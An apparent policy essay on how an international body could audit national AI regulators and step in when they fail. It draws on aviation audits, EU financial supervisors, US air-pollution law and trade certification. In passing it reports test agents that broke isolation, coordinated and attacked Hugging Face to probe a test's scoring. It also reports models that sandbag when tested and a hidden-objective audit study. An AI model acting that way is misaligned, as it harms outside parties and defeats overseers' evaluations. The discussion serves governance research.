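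Some of these gaps may close. An American bill would give the centre $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a House hearing covered by FedScoop that the centre needs about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the same hearing that the necessary experts can easily earn more in the private sector. A new federal task force will also consider whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would give the government more information, but it would not give it access to models before release.

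### How aviation measures oversight

Aviation has a better way to find out whether a state can regulate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999. Because it audits regulators rather than airlines, it is a close match for a body that supervises AI regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* names ICAO as a precedent for an organisation that would set AI standards and help states apply them.

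ICAO's auditors use eight "critical elements". Five concern whether the state has built an oversight system:

- basic aviation law
- detailed operating regulations
- an organised and funded authority
- qualified technical staff
- technical guidance and tools

The other three concern whether the state uses that system to license and certify people and companies, keep inspecting them afterwards, and resolve the safety problems it finds.

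The auditors break these elements down into several hundred questions, such as whether the state has a procedure for certifying an airline and can show that it followed it. Each answer is satisfactory or not. The "effective implementation" score is then simple:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

In the mid-2020s the world average score was a little under 70%, short of the 75% that ICAO's safety plan had set as a goal for 2022. Qualified staff was among the weakest elements, and AI evaluators are also hard to hire. India raised its score from about 70% to 85% in an audit in late 2022. Less than three years later, an Indian parliamentary committee found that nearly half the posts at the country's aviation regulator were vacant.

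ICAO therefore has a separate warning for dangerous gaps, called a "significant safety concern". It applies when a state lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating without meeting minimum international requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. A state can receive one whatever its overall score. ICAO published such a concern about Thailand in June 2015, after auditors found problems with how it certified airlines and Thailand failed to fix them in time. Other countries then restricted new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017, after the Thai regulator had recertified the airlines.

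Years can pass between full audits, and a regulator with satisfactory procedures on paper can still miss an unsafe aircraft. The United States has long scored well in the audits, yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. AI regulators rely even more on developers' own tests, so an AI audit should check in particular whether anyone else repeats them.

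### A worked score for AI

An AI audit could use the same formula with the five capacities in place of the eight elements. Suppose the auditors ask 50 questions in two invented countries, Northland and Southland, and every question applies to both:

| Capacity | Questions | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to compel | 12 | 11 (92%) | 8 (67%) |
| Access to models and records | 10 | 9 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
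| Expert staff | 12 | 10 (83%) | 7 (58%) |
| Computing resources | 8 | 8 (100%) | 5 (63%) |
| Power to enforce a stop | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| Total | 50 | 40 (80%) | 32 (64%) |

Northland looks much better, but suppose that its two satisfactory answers in the last row concern market withdrawals, and it has no power to stop a model before release. Its regulator would obtain the hospital model, test it thoroughly and learn that it can break into hospitals, but could only warn the developer, not delay the release. Southland's testers would be slower and might miss the problem, but if they found it, they could make the developer wait.

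Giving each capacity equal weight barely changes the result, since Northland still averages 78%. Using the lowest score instead puts Southland ahead, by 58% to 25%, but then a state could fail because it lacked a few training manuals. A better method would be to copy ICAO and mark a few questions as essential. One might be whether a named official can, within a day, order a developer to delay a release. If the answer is no and the country still lets a developer release frontier models, the international body should raise a concern, however high the country's average.

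An audit result shouldn't settle a dispute by itself. Article 17(3) concerns inability "in a particular case", and this is worth keeping because Northland's parliament might pass an emergency law when the hospital model appears, and a country with a high score might have no experts on some new danger. A poor result could create a presumption that the regulator is unable, which the state could rebut with evidence about the model in question. The body would then have done most of the fact-finding before a decision was needed.

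The body could also visit far more often than ICAO does. Nearly every country has an aviation industry, but only a few host frontier developers, so yearly audits would be affordable. Some changes should trigger an immediate reassessment. The American centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, so a score from March would have been a poor guide to its state in August.

Regulators will learn what the auditors want to see, and a live exercise would be harder to prepare for than a questionnaire. The auditors could give the regulator a model in which they had planted a dangerous ability and see whether its staff find it. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.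 Such an exercise would test both the skill of the regulator's staff and their access to the model, though a planted danger may be easier to find than a real one.

### Help before takeover

If a regulator is honest but weak, the obvious response is to help it. Article 93(10) of the Rome Statute allows the ICC to assist a state that is investigating crimes within the Court's jurisdiction, if the state asks. The Court's prosecutors also spent years encouraging Guinea to hold its own trial over a 2009 massacre at a stadium in Conakry. In July 2024 a Guinean court convicted the former military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, of crimes against humanity. The country's president pardoned him eight months later, which technical assistance could not have prevented.

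In the Gaddafi case, the ICC noted that Libya also had support from the EU, several governments and UN agencies. UN experts had advised Libyan prosecutors on planning trials. The judges took this help into account, but training could not give the government custody of Gaddafi, who was held in Zintan.

Outsiders can likewise lend AI regulators experts, computing power and test methods, but not a statute or the authority to enforce it. The British institute would gain little from more evaluators on loan because it mainly lacks statutory powers, which only Parliament can grant. A small country with good laws and no testers is a much better candidate for such help.

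Pooled testing would suit a country whose regulator lacks capacity. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes differences in governance capacity as an obstacle to cooperation, and mentions joint testing of frontier models through an international network of AI safety institutes. The American and British institutes have also agreed to share research and testing. A shared laboratory would let several countries use the same scarce experts. It would not need to make any decisions, because each regulator could apply its own law to the results.

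A developer may trust British testers but refuse a laboratory with Chinese staff, and its government may support the refusal. Smaller groups of friendly countries could avoid that problem, but they would leave out some of the states that need help. The host state would also depend on foreigners who might withdraw their help during a trade dispute. To reduce that dependence, it should use the arrangement to train its own people, perhaps by requiring a few of them to take part in every test.

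Regulators can also borrow evaluators from companies. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published, through a partnership with the American centre, DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge models' risks in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake doesn't make the benchmark bad, but a regulator that uses it should have someone who can judge its quality.

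A draft American bill described by Transformer would go further by having the centre license private auditors and requiring frontier companies to have one. The companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. AP notes that companies can currently limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. Licensed auditors would therefore add to a regulator's expertise, but the regulator would gain access and the power to stop anything only if the law provided for them separately.

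A state that accepts help assessing the hospital model should have to hold the model back until the borrowed evaluators have finished. By saying that it cannot assess the model, its regulator has also admitted that it has no basis for allowing the release. A rich government that keeps asking for help it could easily pay for may be underfunding its regulator on purpose, in which case it is shielding the developer.

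### If nobody can evaluate the model

There is good evidence that no regulator can reliably evaluate a frontier model. A sceptic might add that an international body would do no better, so a national regulator's capacity is beside the point. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where a test that checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Since evaluators struggle even with this task, their verdicts on hospital networks should be treated with caution.

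An international body would also recruit from the same small group of experts. If it paid well, it might hire away the British institute's best people and leave both bodies worse at evaluation than the institute had been. Borrowing national staff for a few months would do less damage, but it would not produce new knowledge about how to test agents.

However, much of the inability described above comes from a lack of authority, not from the limits of science. The British institute can find vulnerabilities but cannot order a developer to fix them, and the American centre can test a model but cannot make other officials read the results. In the hospital example, a test has already revealed the danger, and the remaining question is whether anyone can make the developer wait. An international body with the necessary powers could help in such cases even if it were no better at evaluation than anyone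 else.

The sceptic is right about the cases that remain, in which experts with full access still cannot tell whether a model is safe. Moving the decision to an international body would change who guesses. The treaty would have to specify in advance whether, in such cases, a developer may release a model until someone shows that it is dangerous or must wait until someone shows that it is safe enough. That is a political choice about risk, and governments should make it openly when they negotiate the treaty instead of leaving it to evaluators.

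Before it takes anything over, the body should also have to show that it can supply what the state lacks. The ICC never had to do this in the Saif al-Islam Gaddafi case, and it never gained custody of him. A Libyan court sentenced him to death in his absence in 2015, despite what Libya had told the judges about such trials, and he was shot dead in February 2026 with the ICC's charges still pending, as Khaleej Times' *Saif al-Islam, son of late Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, has been killed* (2026) reported. The first ICC case from Libya to go to trial concerns a different suspect, and judges confirmed the charges only in July 2026, after 15 years of investigation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026). An AI body should undergo the same audit as the regulators it inspects and publish its score.

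## Acting in time: step-in procedures and their deadlines

An international body could judge a regulator correctly and still act too late. A criminal court that takes ten years to convict someone has let the victims down, but the conviction can still be right. If the developer plans to release the hospital model in ten days and the regulator needs eleven to examine it, the regulator will miss its best chance to prevent the harm, and probably its only chance if the developer publishes the model's weights.

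Because the International Criminal Court deals with past crimes, its procedure can allow months of argument over who should hold the trial. AI regulators often have to act before a release or during training, when nothing has gone wrong and perhaps nothing will. An international backstop therefore needs tests it can apply before a failure happens, and deadlines short enough for it to act in time.

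### Judging a failure before it happens

For the hospital model, the international body would have to ask what the regulator is going to do in the next ten days:

| Test | Question before the release | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Will a public authority have examined this danger by the release date? | No dated request, interview or test, and none planned that could finish in time |
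| Unwillingness | Could the planned review discover the danger? | A test plan that leaves the danger out, or approval promised before the results |
| Inability | Can the regulator finish its review in time, or delay the release until it has? | Tests that take three weeks, and no official who can order a delay |

The body could find most of this evidence in a calendar and a test plan. For a danger during training, the deadline would be the next risky step, such as giving the developer's agents internet access. Usually only the developer knows when that step will happen, so the treaty would have to require advance notice of such steps.

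The body would also need some evidence that the model is dangerous, since neglecting a safe model does no harm. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has a useful standard for urgent cases. It can order "provisional measures" before deciding who is right if the right a state claims is plausible and there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. The hospital model would probably meet a similar standard, because of its test result, its approaching release date and the irreversible harm that an attack on a patient's ventilator could cause.

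Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would like tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, but such a trial takes far longer than ten days. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence that their models are safe. A reasonable compromise is to allow a short pause after a worrying test result, during which the developer can produce its evidence, and to require stronger proof of danger for a longer pause.

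Prevention also has a political disadvantage. If a pause works, nobody can show that the harm would have occurred without it, so the body will often appear to have overreacted.

### Europe's financial supervisors

European finance has the most detailed step-in procedure. In 2011, after the financial crisis exposed weak supervision, the EU set up three authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. National supervisors still oversee most firms day to day. Schammo's *Actions and inactions in the investigation of breaches of Union law* calls the authorities' power to step in "intervention" because they can give binding orders without permanently taking over supervision, which is close to what a backstop would do.

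Regulation 1093/2010 governs the European Banking Authority (EBA). In the version that the European Union (2025) published, Article 17 deals with a national supervisor that breaks EU law or fails to apply it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The EBA informs the supervisor and opens an investigation. There is no deadline for doing so.
2. Within two months, it may recommend what the supervisor should do. The supervisor has ten working days to reply and a month to comply.
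3. If the supervisor does not comply, the European Commission may issue a formal opinion requiring it to act. The Commission must do this within three months of the recommendation, or four if it extends the deadline.
4. If the supervisor ignores the formal opinion, the EBA may order the bank itself to comply with the law, which can mean stopping a practice. This order overrides earlier national decisions.

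The EBA can take the last step only if the rule binds banks directly and timely action is needed to protect fair competition or the financial system. An AI treaty would similarly need rules that bind developers directly. Otherwise the international body would be ordering a company to fulfil a duty that only its government has.

The procedure can start very late. On 23 October 2017, the Commission asked the EBA to look into how the Maltese authorities had supervised Pilatus Bank. According to the EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2018), the EBA announced a formal investigation of Malta's anti-money-laundering agency 226 days later, on 6 June 2018. Its recommendation followed on 11 July. The Commission issued its formal opinion on 8 November, using this power for the first time (Wahl, *Commission Urges Maltese Watchdog to Comply with EU’s AML Rules*). The whole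 process took 381 days without missing a legal deadline, because well over half of that time passed before any deadline applied.

In Bulgaria, the EBA was quicker once it had started. According to the EBA, the central bank had closed two banks in June 2014, and their customers could not get at their money. EU law required compensation within 25 working days. The EBA (2014) announced an investigation on 25 September. Its *Recommendation to the Bulgarian National Bank and Bulgarian Deposit Insurance Fund* (2014) followed 22 days later, when customers of the first bank had been waiting for 119 days.

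A case about Danske Bank failed for a different reason. In February 2019, the EBA opened an investigation into the Danish and Estonian supervisors over money laundering at the bank's Estonian branch. The EBA met its two-month deadline, but its board rejected the proposed finding of a breach (EBA, 2019). The board's voting members are the national supervisors. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* reports that the two supervisors under investigation voted against the finding. The European Court of Auditors later found evidence that board members had been lobbied while they were considering a possible breach. Under an AI treaty, the host state should have no vote on its own case and preferably should not be present when the case is discussed.

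The authorities have rarely used Article 17. When Schammo wrote, in about 2018, the EBA had issued two recommendations, to Bulgaria and Malta, and no case had gone through all the steps. The European Commission's *On the operation of the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs)* (2022) still described the procedure as "very rarely used". According to IEU Monitoring's summary of the auditors' findings, the EBA had never opened a money-laundering investigation on its own initiative, and the Commission mostly asked for one after media reports.

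The small number of cases may partly reflect success, since the authorities also settle some problems informally. But Schammo is concerned about complaints that are never pursued. The authorities have wide discretion to shelve a complaint, and ordinary complainants can hardly ever appeal. An AI body with the same discretion could protect a powerful host state by never opening a case. The body should have to answer a formal request from an affected state within a few days and give reasons if it refuses.

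### Emergencies and the limits of discretion

Article 18 of the same regulation allows faster action. The Council of the EU, which consists of national ministers, must first declare an emergency. The EBA can then order national supervisors to act. It can give orders directly to banks if a supervisor disobeys, the breach is clear and the matter is urgent. No step has a minimum waiting period, so the procedure could in principle take a few days. The declaration expires after a month unless the Council renews it.

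However, the ministers have no deadline for declaring an emergency, and they appear never to have declared one, even during the pandemic. The think tank cep proposed letting the Commission declare one too. The ministers have good reason to hesitate, because announcing a banking emergency could cause a run on the banks. For AI, a public declaration would probably cause less panic, but attackers might learn from it which model to look for. The body should be able to act first and publish the details later.

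The securities markets authority, ESMA, can restrict short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. It does not need politicians to activate this power. It may step in only if there is a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and national authorities have not acted or have not done enough. National authorities therefore come first, as in a backstop. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, ESMA lowered the threshold at which investors had to report short positions. It renewed the measure several times and let it end a year later.

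Britain asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down ESMA's power, but the Court upheld it in January 2014, in Case C-270/12. A doctrine dating from 1958 bars the EU from giving an agency so much discretion that it can make economic policy. Schammo explains that the judges found ESMA's powers "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. ESMA had to consider many factors, consult other bodies, notify national authorities and review its measures at least every three months.

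The ruling would not bind a body outside the EU, but it is another reason to limit an AI body to factual questions, such as whether a model has passed a specified hacking test, and to let governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Federal plans in American air pollution law

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common air pollutants, and each state writes a plan to meet them. If a state fails to write one, the EPA writes a federal plan for it. Pollution from one state often drifts into others, so the EPA acts partly on behalf of the states downwind, much as an international body would act on behalf of affected countries.

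Section 110 of the Clean Air Act normally gives a state up to three years to submit a plan after the EPA sets a new limit. If the state submits nothing, the EPA has six months to find that it has failed to do so, and then two years to issue a federal plan, unless it approves a state plan first. If the state submits a poor plan, the EPA has a further year to review it, so six and a half years can pass between the new limit and a federal plan without anyone missing a deadline.

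The EPA doesn't have to use all this time. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the agency may issue a federal plan as soon as it rejects a state's plan. In December 2010, the EPA found that seven states lacked the necessary permit rules for greenhouse gases and imposed federal rules within days. The states had accepted an early deadline because, from January, companies would otherwise have been unable to get valid permits for some large new plants. The states, the companies and the EPA therefore all wanted a quick takeover.

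The outcome was very different when pollution could continue during the dispute. The EPA tightened its ozone limit in 2015, and state plans to protect downwind neighbours were due in 2018. The EPA issued a federal plan for 23 states in 2023, but the Supreme Court suspended it in June 2024 while litigation continued. The EPA has used federal plans much more often than the European authorities have used Article 17, sometimes for more than 20 states at once. But it misses its own deadlines, and environmental groups then have to sue.

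An AI treaty should therefore pay close attention to whether a developer can release a model while a decision is pending. Delay helps the developer if the release can go ahead until somebody objects. Otherwise, the developer will press its own regulator to decide.

### How long the law allows

The longest lawful time from an alarm to a binding order depends on what counts as the alarm. The table uses the earliest formal event in each procedure:

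| Procedure | Event that starts the clock | Time limits | Longest lawful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA, Article 17 | EBA opens an investigation | 2 months for a recommendation; 3 more for a formal opinion, or 4 if extended | 6 months for an opinion that binds the supervisor; no fixed limit for an order to the bank |
| EBA, Article 18 | Request to declare an emergency | None for the ministers; the EBA sets the supervisor's deadline | No limit, though days are possible |
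| Clean Air Act, no state plan | New pollution limit | 3 years for the state; 6 months for a finding of failure; 2 years for a federal plan | 5½ years |
| Clean Air Act, poor state plan | New pollution limit | As above, plus 1 year for review | 6½ years |
| Rome Statute, Article 18 | Prosecutor notifies states | 1 month to claim the case; review 6 months after deferral | 7 months to the first scheduled review; no limit for a decision |

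In practice, the ICC can take much longer. In the Venezuelan dispute, the Prosecutor opened an investigation in November 2021, and the appeals judges did not settle who should handle it until March 2024.

An AI incident can be over before the first of these deadlines. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Leicht stresses in *Locked Down* that the model did this without instruction. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.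 They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

If an AI body with the EBA's deadlines had opened an investigation on 16 July, the day of the disclosure, it could lawfully have issued its formal opinion to the American regulator as late as 16 January 2027. If it had used the Rome Statute's deadline instead, the United States could have waited until 16 August just to reply.

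Even a one-day deadline would not have stopped the attack, which ended before Hugging Face made it public. For the next four days, nobody had publicly identified the developer responsible, so the body would not have known which regulator to ask. But it could have acted usefully after 20 July. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). No American law required a regulator to check the company's repairs before training resumed. A body with a deadline of one or two weeks could have asked whether anyone had checked them and, if nobody had, pressed for a longer pause, perhaps in time to prevent another attack.

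### Three ways to act faster

A treaty could shorten these procedures by allowing temporary orders, setting automatic triggers or treating a state's silence as failure. But each of these measures would sometimes stop a developer or overrule a regulator that had done nothing wrong.

With a temporary order, the body pauses a release or a training run first and examines the case afterwards. International courts can issue such orders within a day. In March 1999, a day after Germany asked it to act, the ICJ ordered the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The order came in time, but Arizona still executed him that day. The ICJ later confirmed that such orders are binding.

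The main drawback of temporary orders is that the body has to decide before it knows much. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. If the company was right, its customers needlessly lost a useful product, including any who were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Companies also need a way to defend themselves afterwards. *Emergency! But What about Legal Protection in the EU?* (2018) asks whether EU law has adequate safeguards for private parties when EU bodies use emergency powers against them.

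Temporary measures may also become permanent. Leicht observes that the American government often partly reverses its improvised controls on AI, but that "something usually sticks". The best protection is an expiry date that applies unless the body renews the measure. Under the original 2010 text of the EBA's regulation, temporary bans on financial activities lapsed after three months unless the EBA renewed them. ESMA had a similar rule when it banned the sale of binary options, a kind of all-or-nothing bet, to ordinary investors in 2018. It renewed the ban every three months and let it lapse in 2019, after most national regulators had adopted their own. This returned power to the national level, as should happen with a backstop.

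An automatic trigger removes the initial decision altogether. If a model passes a threshold in the treaty, the release stops until someone has examined it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for models that developers use internally, and borrows the idea from the capital rules for banks. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, such as isolation from networks. One of his measures, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

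compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.8. If its developer believes it is almost completely isolated and gives it a reach of 0.01, the result is 8 × 10^23. If the model can get out and its reach is actually 0.5, the true figure is 4 × 10^25, 50 times as high. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have looked safest just before they broke out. Mehta anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, but the right minimum is hard to know in advance.

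Mehta also warns that developers can game a trigger with a single sharp threshold by stopping training just below it, and that some models deliberately underperform when they detect a test. He would therefore adjust most safeguards gradually, and tighten them immediately only when a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability.

Triggers based on training compute are harder to dispute but cruder. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for international thresholds that range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. The lowest threshold would stop many harmless models. Even a trigger based on a hacking test would stop models that pass the test but pose little danger in practice, for the reason Righetti gives.

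Under a presumption of failure, the body treats a state that doesn't answer as if it had done nothing. EU banking law has a version of this in Article 19 of the EBA's regulation. If one supervisor asks another to act and has no satisfactory decision after two months, the supervisors must notify the EBA that they disagree. When supervisors miss the deadline for a joint decision, the law can presume a disagreement, and the EBA can settle it. The supervisors must also postpone their individual decisions while the EBA deals with the matter. At the ICC, by contrast, the Prosecutor has to stop when a state challenges the court's right to hear a case.

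A presumption will sometimes penalize governments that are honest but slow. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unread for almost 36 hours, so with a 24-hour deadline the presumption would have applied to an Australian agency that had not yet seen the message. A state could also avoid the presumption just by sending a polite letter, so a reply should count only if it names a dated step, such as a test that begins on Thursday.

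A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the costs. Suppose that the body receives 100 alarms, that the host state really is failing to deal with a dangerous model in 10 of them, and that the other 90 are false:

| Remedy | Real failures caught | Wrongful pauses | Length of each | Total wrongful delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary order | 8 | 18 | 14 days | 252 days |
| Automatic trigger | 9 | 27 | 10 days | 270 days |
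| Presumption from silence | 4 | 9 | 3 days | 27 days |

The presumption does little harm because the state can end the pause by replying, but it misses every state that replies and then conducts a sham review. The automatic trigger catches the most failures but also causes the most wrongful pauses. These results depend heavily on how common real failures are. Temporary orders lead to about two wrongful pauses for every justified one, but that would rise to about 25 if only one alarm in 100 were real and the body made mistakes at the same rate.

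### A timetable for the hospital model

The three remedies work better together because each can limit the drawbacks of another. The failed safety test could trigger an automatic three-day hold, starting when the developer reports the result to its regulator and the international body. A wrongful hold would be short and would often cause no delay, as with the hospital model, whose developer was going to wait ten days anyway.

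Within those three days, the regulator would have to clear the model, extend the hold itself or name the steps it would take before the release. If the regulator did not answer, the body could order a pause of 14 days. It could do the same if the answer revealed one of the problems in the first table, such as a test plan that left out hospital networks, but it would have to give its reasons in writing. The pause would end as soon as the regulator began a proper review and imposed its own hold on the release. Otherwise it would expire after 14 days, unless the other members voted to renew it based on better evidence.

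Two weeks may not be enough to understand a new model, but the AI body would mostly be checking whether a regulator had done its work. In Bulgaria, the EBA took only 22 days from opening an investigation to issuing a recommendation. The AI body would also need staff on duty at weekends, which few international organisations have outside their crisis centres.

The developer might wait until the ninth day to report the test result, hoping that everyone would be too rushed to object. The three-day hold should therefore run in full no matter when the report arrives, even if that postpones the launch.

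## What the international body could do once a state has failed

A 14-day pause on the hospital model is useful only if the developer obeys it. Suppose the host state's regulator never answers, the international body orders the pause, and the developer says it will release the model anyway because its own government has not objected. The body has no police, so whatever it does next depends on other people's help. It could have five powers, listed here from the least to the most intrusive:

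| Power | Who has to cooperate | If the host state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | Whoever holds the evidence | The finding appears anyway, with gaps |
| Inspect | The host state and the developer | The body can only report the refusal |
| Withdraw recognition | Other members, which stop relying on the host state's approvals | Members test the model themselves or do without it |
| Restrict trade | Members that buy AI products or supply chips | The restrictions still apply, at a cost to both sides |
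| Give orders to the developer | The developer's national courts, or whoever controls its computers | The order probably fails, unless the computers are in another country |

The host state can defeat an order to stop the release by telling the developer to ignore it. Withdrawing recognition is a much milder measure, but it works without the host state's help.

The body can publish a finding with few resources, and the host state cannot prevent it. In the case of the hospital model, the body could announce that no regulator has examined the danger and privately tell hospitals which software to repair. The repairs might protect more patients than the announcement, especially if the host government does not care about its reputation.

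Inspection requires much more cooperation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the inspection rules of 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other, while about half of the treaties with many members use an international organisation's inspectors. Some treaties let a member demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but members tend not to use this right against a country that a great power protects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore have unusual patterns of computer use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

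An automatic trigger could detect a secret training run but not a weak filter on the hospital model, because that model looks like any other from the outside. Inspectors would have to test it, and the host state can refuse them entry. Inspectors would also be hard to hire, since international arms inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier developers may earn several times as much.

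Withdrawing recognition matters only if members normally accept each other's safety approvals. Once the body withdraws recognition from a state, every other member has to examine that state's models itself before allowing their sale. This is inconvenient for developers even if no country bans their models. Smaller members without their own testers would need a shared laboratory or would have to wait for a larger country's results.

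### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed plan for restricting trade comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge governments' oversight, much as aviation audits do, and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. The scheme would work as follows:

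1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with regulators, companies and researchers.
2. It certifies a state that has written the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Members ban the import of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those states.
5. In a stricter version, a state must adopt the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

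The standards could require states to license training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

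The fifth step is meant to keep countries from leaving the cost of sanctions to others. Under the stricter version, a member that kept buying from an uncertified state would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would be the default, and members would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few large markets could set off further departures. If Japan left, for example, South Korea would have to choose between trading with Japan and keeping its certificate.

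They expect little difficulty with trade law, because world trade agreements allow restrictions that protect health, safety or essential security interests, as long as these do not discriminate arbitrarily. Customs enforcement would be harder, because officers can tell whether a company is buying direct access to a foreign model but can hardly tell whether an engineer used that model to design a car door. A ban on the model itself would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

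National regulators would also keep developers' technical secrets from foreign inspectors. This makes the plan more acceptable to host states, but the IAIO would have to rely on a regulator's account of a company that the regulator may be shielding. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so states could still avoid oversight by reclassifying systems as military.

Chips are easier to control than finished products, and Belfield's agreement would also deny them to states without certified regulation. Belfield points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. By comparison, each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. But governments already use access to chips for other purposes. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips and minerals, as making membership conditional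 on geopolitical alignment. An uncertified state might reasonably suspect that it was denied chips because of its alliances rather than its regulation.

Certification is too slow for emergencies. The IAIO would judge a state's whole system, and it could hardly do so fairly in ten days. Certification might have persuaded the host state to build a better regulator years before the hospital model existed, but it would not stop the release.

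### When exclusion costs more than compliance

Whether the threat works depends on how much business the developer would lose. Exclusion costs it more than compliance if:

sales × profit margin × members' share × (1 − share recovered elsewhere) > cost of compliance

Take an invented developer with sales of $40 billion a year, half of which is profit. Complying with the standards would cost it $2 billion a year in tests, staff and delayed releases. If the members buy 30% of its products, exclusion costs it $6 billion in profit. But computing power is scarce, so the developer may be able to sell the capacity it no longer needs to customers elsewhere. The last column assumes that it recovers 60% of the lost profit this way:

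| Members' share of sales | Yearly loss, nothing recovered | Yearly loss, 60% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 10% | $2.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 30% | $6.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 40% | $8.0 billion | $3.2 billion |

If the developer recovers none of what it loses through exclusion, exclusion becomes the more expensive choice once the members buy more than 10% of its products. If it recovers 60%, the threshold rises to 25%. These thresholds double to 20% and 50% if the developer also thinks there is only an even chance that the members will keep the ban in place.

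This helps to explain a disagreement about middle powers, the countries that matter economically but host few frontier developers. LaForge and Orr's plan for conditional market access, which PYMNTS summarises, depends on such countries having enough leverage. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls pursuing leverage unrealistic and would prefer that they work on using AI well at home. A large bloc could probably pass the 25% threshold on paper. It is less likely to reach 50%, which it needs if developers doubt its resolve, and its own companies would press for the model's return from the first week.

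The calculation also leaves out the host government, which is the one that needs the certificate. A developer that stands to lose $6 billion will lobby for better regulation, but its government may care more about staying ahead of a rival country. Another developer in the same country would also lose its foreign customers, however good its own safety work.

### What financial blacklists achieve

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to fight money laundering, has used public lists against lax states for more than two decades. Its grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them by an agreed date. Its black list names those with the worst weaknesses. At the end of October 2026, the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*.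 The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for now it asks only for stricter checks on business with Myanmar.

Grey-listing works mainly because foreign banks fear trouble with their own regulators and cut back business with the listed country, even though the listing doesn't ban any transactions. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the list. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

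In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to separate the effect of the listing from changes that investors had already made during the FATF's long evaluation. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion would lose $130 million to $260 million, which is less than the $760 million implied by the older estimate, also based on quarterly GDP, but still enough to worry a finance minister.

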